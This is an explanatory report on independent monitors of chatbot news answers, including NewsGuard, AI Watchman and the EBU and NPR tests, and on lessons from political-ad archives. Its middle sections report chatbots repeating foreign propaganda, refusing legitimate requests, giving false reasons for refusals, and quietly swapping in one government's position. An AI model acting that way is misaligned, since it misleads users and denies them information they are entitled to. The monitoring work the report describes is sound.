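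Mistakes will still happen. Sarkar first reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible, then withdrew the finding. The more likely cause was Sarkar's own software, which timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the service had already retired the models.

Staff should distinguish a correction from an update. When new evidence appears, such as the missile video from Minab, they should write a new reference answer but leave earlier scores unchanged. If they overlooked a report that was already public, they have to rescore every answer the mistake affected and publish the old score, the new score and the reason. They should keep each release of the data under its own number, so that someone who cited a figure from release 14 can still find it, along with the correction.

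### Harmful, copyrighted and private text

Some of the stored text would cause problems if published online. Requests for propaganda can produce ready-made articles, and false answers may accuse living people of crimes. A public archive could also worsen the data voids described earlier. If an observatory put 500 answers about the invented Danish pilot on separate web pages, chatbots could find those pages and repeat the story. It would be safer to publish such answers in downloadable files that search engines don't index, with the reference answer beside each one. The most harmful texts could be given only to researchers who apply for them, while their scores stay public.

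Copyright mainly affects the saved copies of cited pages. The observatory can keep the full copies private and publish only the link, the time of saving, a hash and the sentence the chatbot relied on. AI Watchman avoids the problem because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its text with attribution. For the observatory's own code and data, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends explicit licences, because other researchers may otherwise not know what they can reuse.

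No donated conversations should go in the public archive. A researcher found more than 130,000 shared chatbot conversations readable on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. Some people may not have realised that sharing a link could make a conversation permanently public.

### Who keeps the archive

The current datasets depend on companies with a stake in AI. Cen and colleagues published theirs on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as did Vasilyev. AI Watchman uses GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, the maker of Copilot. Both platforms are convenient places to publish, but neither should hold the only copy of a dataset.

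The Internet Archive is an obvious second place to store the records. Its *Wayback Machine Labs* lists more than 38,000 articles, datasets and other items from the news site FiveThirtyEight, which the Archive preserved after Disney deleted it. The Archive has also begun to collect chatbot answers itself. *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) describes a project that puts scheduled questions to many chatbots and saves the exchanges in the Wayback Machine. Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the project a work in progress.

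But the Internet Archive could also lose funding or a lawsuit, so a university or national library in another country should keep a copy as well. Storing the text would be cheap, because at about 3 kilobytes per answer, the 1.3 million answers a year from the weekly observatory described earlier would take up roughly 4 gigabytes. Screenshots and saved web pages would need far more space, so a project short of money would be tempted to drop them.

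The observatory should sign these agreements while it still has staff and funding. The agreements should specify who receives both the public and the private files, who may open the private ones, and when the remaining secret questions become public. If the project closed without such terms, its successor might inherit years of scores but not the saved pages needed to check them.

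## What existing monitors do and what they have found

Two existing projects test chatbots repeatedly. Since July 2024, NewsGuard's AI False Claims Monitor has measured how often leading chatbots repeat false news claims. The university project AI Watchman has tracked refusals since summer 2025. No existing project combines a fixed panel, regular rounds, the apps people use and a public archive of answers.

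The other large tests ran only once or twice. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC, covered the most languages. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, assessed chatbots' answers about the news ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes the results. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports the results.

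| | NewsGuard | AI Watchman | EBU | Forum AI | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Company | University researchers | 22 public broadcasters | Company, with academics | Public broadcaster, with NewsGuard |
| Funding | Sells data and testing, including to AI companies | Research money, with no lasting source | The broadcasters | Not in Statement's account | NPR and NewsGuard |
| Timing | Monthly, now quarterly | Weekly or every two weeks | Once, after an earlier BBC round | Once, over several months | Once, in July 2026 |
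| Chatbots | 10 or 11 | GPT models and DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 6, plus 4 search engines |
| Questions | 10 false claims in 3 wordings, new each time | 3,121 Wikipedia texts, the same each time | News questions | More than 3,000 prompts | 15 false claims in 2 wordings |
| Languages | Mostly English | English and Chinese | 14 | Not in Statement's account | English |
| Route | Apparently the apps | API | Consumer versions | Not in Statement's account | Typed by hand |
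| Scoring | Analysts: false, no answer or debunked | Software looks for refusal phrases | Journalists grade accuracy, sourcing and context | Experts with AI help: accuracy, neutrality, sources | Reporters: debunked, muddled or failed |
| Openness | Averages; full reports on request | Code, texts and every answer | Report and list of error types | White paper | Method and examples |
| Main result | More than 28% false (January 2026) | 1.2% to 3.9% refused (2025) | 45% with a significant problem | About 30% with a factual error | About 75% debunked, 7% failed outright |

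The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2025 study of Russian state-linked sources, described earlier, also consisted of a single round. The main results in the table range from 1.2% to 45%, mostly because the projects counted different things.

### NewsGuard's series and the claim that errors doubled

NewsGuard's first test of this kind, in June 2024, used 19 false stories from a network of 167 Russian propaganda sites, some with names like those of local American newspapers. According to Axios, ten chatbots repeated the stories in 181 of 570 answers, or 32%, 29 of them with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted the 144 refusals as free of misinformation. A month later it started its regular monitor, which counts refusals as failures.

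The table below gives the monitor's published results, rounded. It omits months without a comparable figure, such as January 2025, when NewsGuard tested seven languages, and May 2025, when it used only claims from the Pravda network. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often the chatbots were wrong when they answered.

| Edition | False | No real answer | Debunked | False, as a share of real answers |
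|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
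| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

In September 2025, NewsGuard announced that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Both figures are correct, but the result depends on starting in August. From July 2024 to July 2025, the rate fell by a third, from 30% in the first edition, by Sadeghi and colleagues, to 20% by NewsGuard's own count. It also fell between December 2024 and August 2025. With only ten claims per edition, swings of this size are to be expected even if the chatbots don't change.

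The subtitle of NewsGuard's press release, "average fail rate doubles", added to the confusion. In the monthly reports, "fail rate" means false answers plus non-answers. By that definition the rate fell, as NewsGuard explains further down in the release.

NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots gained live web search, stopped declining to answer and began repeating what they found on unreliable sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes its conclusion that "eschewing caution has had a real cost". The series supports only part of this explanation. Non-answers almost disappeared, but the share of real answers that were false changed little, averaging 34% in the six editions of 2024 and 31% in the five of 2025. Because the chatbots answered more often, false answers rose slightly, from 26% of all responses to 29%, and correct ones rose from 50% to 63%. NewsGuard chose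 new claims each month, so these averages may also reflect easier or harder claims.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for January 2026 at more than 28%, close to most of the 2025 results. It tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. NewsGuard tested the same number again in May and published the results on 8 June, but its public announcement gave no percentage, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report.

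#### Naming the chatbots

NewsGuard's monitor published only averages for its first year. The company explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that naming the worst performer would suggest that one company could solve an industry-wide problem. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered the names only to employees of AI companies. NewsGuard first named the chatbots publicly when it published its August 2025 results on 4 September, saying the stakes had grown too high for anonymity.

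The averages had hidden large differences between chatbots. According to Euronews (2025), Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its answers, Perplexity in 47%, and ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot in 40%, compared with 10% for Claude. Perplexity had gone from repeating none in August 2024 to repeating them in 14 of 30 answers. That increase is too large to be explained by random variation in its wording, although the claims tested were different. Perplexity users could have learned about the increase only after a year.

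#### The business behind the monitor

NewsGuard also sells AI companies private testing, which it says reduces failures by two thirds or more, and licenses them the catalogue of false claims on which the monitor's questions are based. A company with a licence therefore gets the answers to claims that may appear in the test, and its chatbot could score better for that reason alone. Readers could allow for this if NewsGuard identified which tested companies were customers at the time.

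The company gives researchers prompts on request, but it describes these as "fresher" claims, so they are more useful for checking whether chatbots still fail in general than for checking a published percentage. It also notes that repeating an old test will give different results, because fact-checks have since appeared and the chatbots have changed.

### AI Watchman and refusals

AI Watchman tests whether a model will repeat a Wikipedia article. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, chose one fixed version of each page, and translated the pages into Chinese. In each round, their software sends a model the words "repeat after me:" and the text of a page. The software counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

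The method does not require anyone to decide what is true about a contested event. Because the texts never change, a rise in refusals must come from the service, chance or the project's own software. But few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, so the results are weak evidence of how it would answer a question on the same subject.

Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the texts, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The project's clearest result is on topics censored in China, where DeepSeek refused about 31% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%, a difference much too large to be chance.

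GPT-5 refused fewer texts than GPT-4.1, which Dai and colleagues say confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. However, GPT-5 may simply be more likely to repeat long passages. The length of the text was cited in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's, and without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the texts. But the stated reason isn't always reliable. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for not repeating the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

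#### The rise in refusals about Israel

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Fighting in Gaza and ceasefire talks were in the news at the time. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed the same rise.

The evidence for a change of policy is weak. The project collected about ten pages per topic, so the rise amounts to roughly four more refused pages, each tested once. If four pages changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change the same way one time in eight. AI Watchman follows 421 topics, so some will show a jump like this by chance. Overall, GPT-4.1 also refused 173 pages in some rounds and repeated them in others. A year later, Metaxa and Engler wrote more cautiously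 that refusals "may have substantially increased".

To check the rise in refusals about abortion that September, the team sent GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times. The model openly refused 88 times and avoided the request in other ways the remaining 12. It never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The model was clearly avoiding the topic at that point, and one try per page had been too few to show how many pages were affected. But nobody had run the same pages 100 times before the rise, so the evidence of a change still comes from single tries.

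#### Refusals that the software misses

AI Watchman's biggest weakness on geopolitical subjects is that it counts only open refusals. In February 2025, before the regular rounds began, DeepSeek refused to repeat text about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. In April it answered such a request with different text, calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The project's rules count only the first reply as a refusal, so the record would show an improvement even though the user now got one government's position instead of no text. GPT-5 often summarizes or leaves out passages instead of refusing, so its low refusal rate may be misleading in the same way. Dai and colleagues developed software to find such answers but left it out of the regular rounds because checking the results by hand took too long.

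The project still seems to be running. Metaxa and Engler described it in the present tense in August 2026, but the only findings they cite from it date from August and September 2025. They call it a weekly system, while the 2025 paper says the language models are tested every two weeks.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a related test with requests closer to what people might ask for. The Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked models to write flyers and poems criticising governments. Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta itself were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board leaves open whether the companies intended this. This was its first evaluation of language models, so it provides a baseline but can't show a trend.

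### Tests of ordinary news questions

The other two large projects asked about the news in general instead of starting from known falsehoods. For the EBU study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers (EBU 2025, press release). Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

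News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. Heise's *European Broadcasting Union*, for example, reported that the chatbots had misinterpreted the news in 45% of cases, but some of those answers were accurate and had a missing or misleading source.

The EBU's members also have a stake in the result. In the full report, the EBU and BBC complain that AI assistants take traffic away from publishers, and they call for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Journalists who grade a competitor's use of their own reporting may be strict about attribution. But they also know those stories better than most outsiders, so an observatory could use them as graders and have someone else grade a sample of the same answers as a check.

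The most reusable part of the study may be its list of errors. The EBU and BBC's toolkit separates invented links from wrong attributions. It also includes excessive confidence, refusals to answer legitimate news questions, and answers that change too readily with the user's wording. The broadcasters also asked AI companies to regularly publish their own results for each language and market. The study followed a smaller BBC study in February 2025, and in October the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

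#### Forum AI's assessment

Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude more than 3,000 prompts over several months, according to Statement. Experts judged more than 12,000 answers with help from AI. About 30% contained a factual error, nearly a quarter were not politically neutral, and about 15% cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. The error rate was 26% for questions whose answers don't change quickly and 44% for breaking news. By topic, it was 27% for prices and tariffs and 45% for Iran and presidential war powers.

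ChatGPT scored 91.1% for accuracy, Gemini 75.4%, Claude 58.9% and Grok 57.1%. The errors included hundreds of misattributed quotations. In one, Claude attributed a quotation about campaigning to Raúl Grijalva, a member of Congress who had not said it and had died months earlier.

Forum AI also predicted a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms would be "flawed in some material way". The published percentages don't support that figure. Even if no answer had more than one of the three problems, only about 70% would have any of them. The prediction must rest on something else, such as additional faults or a harder set of questions, so the separate rates are better treated as the finding.

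Statement asked the four chatbots to comment on the study and printed their replies at length. Grok replied that its errors came partly from relying on posts from X. A chatbot has no special knowledge of why it failed a test, so these replies are more text for an observatory to score and don't count as a response from the companies.

### The NPR test and what the companies did next

NewsGuard gave NPR 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story, the two organisations wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They left out the third type NewsGuard normally uses, in which someone deliberately tries to produce misinformation. NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into six chatbots, and NPR collected the search results and graded everything.

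The chatbots did well on the whole, debunking the false stories in about three quarters of all answers. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge a false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

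The remaining 33 or so chatbot answers, which NPR calls muddled, neither debunked the story nor failed completely. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NewsGuard would count such an answer as misinformation because its rules make no exception for caveats. Scored that way, the failure rate in the NPR test could be as high as 25%, close to the 28% that NewsGuard reported for January. The two tests may therefore have had similar results, although NPR presented its result as surprisingly good and NewsGuard presented its own as a warning.

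The comparison with search engines is less certain than the comparison among chatbots. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, which favours the search engines because a page with one good link and several bad ones passed. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which supplied a quarter of the pages. If Yandex also accounted for many of the 18 failures, the chatbots' advantage over Google would be smaller than the totals suggest.

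The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, but they varied by company. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story, though there were at most 14 of them. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between.

#### Replies and fixes

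Google said its products had performed well but objected to the method. Its spokesperson argued that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point is fair, because the test doesn't measure how often users see a falsehood. But the questions came from stories that foreign governments were spreading at the time, and the test was about users who look up those stories.

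Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results and that users should check the sources. DuckDuckGo made a criticism similar to Google's and said it fixes answers continuously. OpenAI pointed to its published rules for ChatGPT, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback, and Meta described its protections. Yandex and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't reply.

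Google said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent to Microsoft. If NPR repeated its test, Bing would no longer fail those questions, because it would show no summaries for them. Nothing suggests that Bing would handle the next false story any better. An observatory would need to record the missing summaries as non-answers and ask about similar stories that it had not sent to the company.

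Fact-checks published on the web may help more widely. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the fact-checks made the difference, since fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories that other journalists also cover. And Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after it had written about them.

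### Why the results differ

The projects rank chatbots differently. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Claude had the lowest rate of false claims and ChatGPT's rate was four times as high. In Forum AI's assessment of four chatbots, ChatGPT was by far the most accurate, Claude came third and Grok came last. But Grok had the highest average score when Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues had experts grade eight chatbots on human-rights topics in 2025.

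Differences in scoring probably explain much of this. NewsGuard and NPR ask whether the chatbot accepted one particular falsehood. Forum AI looked for any factual error in the whole answer, so a chatbot that gives more details has more chances to fail. Suppose each statement independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. An answer with 10 statements would then have an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 statements a 45% chance. A chatbot can therefore be good at rejecting propaganda and still score low on accuracy because it invents quotations.

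Prompt wording also matters, since NPR left out NewsGuard's hostile prompts. A test made up mostly of ordinary news questions can't be compared with NPR's or NewsGuard's, because those questions usually contain no false claim for the chatbot to accept.

The dates and products also differ. The companies released new models between August 2025 and the 2026 tests, and AI Watchman uses the API instead of the apps. The product matters even within one company. NPR's results cover both Microsoft's chatbot and its search summaries, and the summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

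Nobody has scored the answers to one project's questions under another project's rules, which would be the simplest way to find out how much each difference between the projects affects their results. NewsGuard's analysts could start by grading NPR's 180 answers under the monitor's rules. Any difference from NPR's totals would come from scoring alone.

### What the projects jointly support

Despite these differences, monitors have repeatedly found that popular chatbots reject most of the false stories put to them but accept or half-accept enough to mislead many people. NewsGuard has found false-answer rates between 18% and 40% in every comparable edition, and NPR's combined rate of failed and muddled answers is also in that range.

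Errors are more common when the news is recent or reliable coverage is scarce. Forum AI's error rates for breaking news and Iran show this, as does Wack's comparison of stories with and without a fact-check. NewsGuard gave the same explanation for its results in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. An observatory of geopolitical events would therefore test chatbots where they are weakest, and its results would look worse than an average over all news.

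Several studies found problems with the sources chatbots cite. The EBU's journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, Forum AI found foreign state-controlled outlets in about 15%, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian state-linked ones in 18%. In NPR's test, AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them, and Claude cited such sites more often in the answers where it failed than in those where it debunked the story. This is consistent with bad search results causing some of the errors, although obscure stories could lead to both bad results and errors.

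The evidence doesn't show whether chatbots in general have become more or less accurate about the news since 2024, and it doesn't support a lasting ranking of them. NewsGuard has the longest series, but it changes its questions in every edition.

### What each project lacks

NewsGuard tests chatbots in regular rounds, and its fact-checks could serve as dated reference answers. It does not keep a fixed core of questions, test true claims alongside false ones, or publish an archive of the chatbots' answers.

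AI Watchman has a fixed panel and a public archive, both of which NewsGuard lacks. It covers two languages, and most of its topics reflect the interests of an American polling organisation. It doesn't test the chatbot apps, check whether answers are true or examine how chatbots handle new events.

The EBU study comes closest to covering the range of languages an observatory would need, and its graders know the local news. It needs to be repeated regularly, and the collection software in AI Forensics' *NGI Search Final Report* can already repeat questions at set intervals. The Forum AI and NPR tests also need further rounds that reuse some of the same questions, and NPR would have to add more languages. NPR cites research in which models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, which its own English-only test could not have found.

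None of these five projects tests how chatbots describe a dispute that evidence can't settle, such as who has the better claim to an island. NewsGuard and NPR choose stories with a known answer, the EBU and Forum AI focus on the news, and AI Watchman records only whether the model repeats a text.

Most of them also ask each question only once. NPR's 180 answers are 30 questions put to six chatbots, and NewsGuard's 330 are 30 prompts put to 11. Dai and colleagues do the same, partly because of cost. They estimate that a year of weekly rounds would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in API fees. Repeating every page 20 times would raise that to between about $220,000 and $290,000. A geopolitical observatory could ask for only the 150 or so of the 3,121 pages that best cover wars, borders and foreign governments, 20 times each, for roughly what AI Watchman would cost now.

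## What political-ad libraries teach

The monitors described above had to collect chatbot answers themselves, because AI companies publish hardly any. By contrast, Facebook and Google opened ad libraries in 2018, which are searchable archives of the political ads they had run. Researchers have since learned a lot about what such archives miss and what happens when a company no longer wants to keep one.

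### From voluntary archives to a legal duty

In September 2017, Facebook disclosed that accounts probably run from Russia had bought about 3,000 ads in the two years around the 2016 US election. Journalists had little chance of finding such ads, because a targeted ad appears only to the people the advertiser selects. US senators proposed a law requiring public files of online political ads, but Congress didn't pass it. Facebook and other companies set up their own archives instead. Facebook's archive showed who paid for each ad, ranges for its cost and number of views, and the age, gender and region of the people who saw it.

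The EU has since passed two laws on the subject. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable repository of all their ads, political or not. Each entry must show the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The entry must stay online for a year after the ad last appeared and may not contain personal data about the people who saw it.

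The second law, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Every political ad needs a label and a transparency notice. The notice must give, among other things, the source of the money and any election the ad is linked to, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Publishers must keep each notice for seven years.

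Researchers have used the libraries to test common beliefs about online campaigning, such as the belief that parties routinely combine many personal details to target small groups of voters. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), by a researcher who studied targeting on Meta's platforms in more than 110 elections, reports that in the median election only 7% of the money went to ads with three or more targeting criteria. Advertisers most often used one, typically location. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), from a group that tracks political ads, found that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of German political ad spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election.

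### The political ads Facebook missed

Such findings are only as reliable as the archive, and Facebook's archive depended on political ads being labelled correctly. Advertisers were supposed to label their own political ads, and Facebook was supposed to catch those who didn't. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) checked how well this worked by collecting 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers that had run political ads.

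The errors they found concern about 189,000 ads that advertisers hadn't declared as political and that Facebook either labelled as political or should have. Facebook missed 61% more ads than it labelled, or about 117,000 missed and 72,000 labelled. In the United States, 55% of the ads it labelled weren't political. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* page includes one from a Las Vegas car dealer. Facebook also mislabelled health messages during the pandemic, and GPB, a public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, quotes Edelson as saying that Facebook had to create an exemption for government health bodies.

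Facebook got 83% of these 189,000 cases wrong. This figure excludes more than 29 million non-political ads that Facebook correctly left alone, so its overall error rate was much lower. The archive held 4.2 million political ads, and the missed ones were less than 3% of the total for these advertisers, mostly because advertisers had declared their ads honestly. Facebook's own checks contributed little, and they worked much worse in some other countries than in the United States.

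Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* notes that the political ads Facebook missed also disappeared from its public archive. At the time, the archive showed ads without a political label only while they were running. The researchers could count the missing ads because they had saved copies before the ads disappeared. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Le Pochat and Edelson concluded that platforms should have to disclose all ads, as Article 39 now requires. An ad is then archived even if the platform fails to recognise it as political.

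### The 2024 test of ad repositories

Mozilla and the Finnish company CheckFirst tested how platforms were complying with Article 39 when it had applied for only a few months. They ran the tests between December 2023 and January 2024, according to Marketing-Interactive's *X, Google, Meta and more fall short at ad transparency, says report*. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* covers 12 repositories from 11 companies, including Google, Meta, TikTok, X and the shopping site Zalando. The testers assessed, among other things, whether people could access the data, whether the search tools worked and whether the contents were accurate.

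No platform's ad library met every criterion. Mozilla's *X's transparency tools 'an utter disappointment'* describes missing data, bugs and poor search features, with X among the worst. CheckFirst added that every company used a different format, so researchers had to convert the data before they could follow one advertiser across platforms. It proposed a common format.

These results are almost three years old, and individual repositories may have improved, but the Commission evidently still sees a problem. In November 2026 it asked researchers, journalists and companies for evidence for its technical guidelines on the repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published a few days earlier, concludes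 that the DSA has so far not made it clearer whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

### Facebook and the NYU researchers

Edelson and colleagues at New York University (NYU) had also built a way to check Facebook's library from outside. For their Ad Observatory, thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw on Facebook. The extension also saved Facebook's explanation of why it had shown the volunteer each ad. The library didn't include these explanations.

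Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. The researchers carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. The dispute was about an independent source of data, but disabling the accounts also cut off the researchers' API access to Facebook's official ad library.

Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated collection, and cited a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied within days that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had some reason to worry about outside data collection, because an academic's app had given the consultancy Cambridge Analytica data on tens of millions of users, most of whom hadn't consented. But the NYU volunteers had chosen to take part, and Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect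 their friends' posts.

The shutdown didn't end this kind of research. The audit of Facebook's labelling appeared a year later, using ads the researchers had collected before they lost their accounts. Who Targets Me was still inviting people to install its own browser extension in September 2026. The danger for an observatory is that a company could close both its app accounts and its API accounts on the same day.

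### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, obstacles to researchers' access to data, and an ad repository that was neither transparent enough nor reliably accessible. The Commission found the repository lacked basic information, such as the content of an ad and the legal entity that had paid for it.

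A legal duty can force a company to open an ad archive without making the archive useful. Mozilla and CheckFirst found X's ad repository badly deficient more than a year and a half before the European Commission fined the company. The Commission's inquiry took two years, according to Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the decision gave X another 90 working days, until spring 2026, to address the problems with the repository and researchers' access. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026.

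### How Google's archive disappeared

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the TTPA took effect, citing "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" (statement reproduced by the French institute Cnam, 2025). Meta also left the market. Google said in its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) that past EU election ads would "remain publicly accessible", subject to its retention policies.

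404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reports that Google's tool no longer showed political ads from any EU country, although a week earlier people could still search them back to 2018. The Irish newsletter writer Liz Carolan noticed the removal on 28 September 2025. Google may have kept a copy, but historians can't use a copy they can't see. In the Irish Times, Carolan (2025) called the creation of the company archives "a hollow victory" and urged Google to reverse its decision and Meta not to erase its own archive.

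Meta's records seem to have fared better at first. The AlgoSoc article, published a month after Meta stopped taking political ads, still used spending totals from Meta's library going back to January 2022. Those totals don't show whether all the ads survived.

The replacement has been slow. The EU is building its own repository of online political ads, run by the Commission instead of the platforms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) sets a common data structure and API for it. A pilot opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the EU's political-ad law took full effect. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers don't have to use the repository until its official launch, for which the Commission has not set a date.

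In the meantime, the public depends largely on what advertisers and publishers report, much of which is incomplete. AlgoSoc examined 65 campaigns in the Dutch election of October 2025 and found that disclosures for only 43 listed the media channels used. The party D66, the biggest spender, left this out for a €2.4 million campaign. According to the civil liberties group Liberties, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed in January 2026 that no authority was responsible for enforcing the law.

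### Why a platform can't publish every answer

ChatGPT will soon have an ad library. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that ads would appear in 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*). On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include an ad repository under Article 39, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The repository will let people look up an ad that appeared below a ChatGPT answer, but not the answer itself. It will probably contain little about wars, because OpenAI excluded political content from its ads at launch.

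Privacy is a good reason to treat ads and answers differently. An ad in ChatGPT is a finished item with a headline, a description and an image, as OpenAI explains to advertisers. Many people may see the same ad, as the advertiser intends. ChatGPT writes an answer for one person, who may have mentioned an illness, an employer or a relative in a war zone. An archive of all answers would expose many of those details even if it left out the questions.

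Removing names wouldn't solve this. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of the users from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot are usually longer and more personal than searches.

Outsiders also have to check a company's record of its chatbot's answers differently from an ad library. A volunteer can prove that an ad library is incomplete with one screenshot of a political ad that should be in it but isn't. Chatbot answers vary by chance, so one answer about Crimea that differs from a published one proves very little, and outsiders need a statistical comparison to check the record.

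### What an observatory can borrow

A publication duty could work if it only required the company to put a fixed set of test questions to its own chatbot regularly and publish the answers, which would involve no user's conversations. A duty to publish every answer would be a mistake. The history of ad libraries suggests several conditions for the narrower duty.

Someone outside the chatbot company should choose the questions. If the law covered "answers on political subjects", the company would have to decide which answers those were, and Facebook's labelling of political ads shows how badly a company can do that. The record also has to include refusals, because a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny by blocking all questions about a war. Liberties similarly argued that platforms must not be able to avoid the TTPA by formally banning political ads.

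Every company should also publish the same fields in the same format from the start. CheckFirst had to propose a common format after 11 companies had built incompatible systems. The items proposed earlier for an observatory's archive, such as the exact question, the time and the model version, could serve as a first draft of that format.

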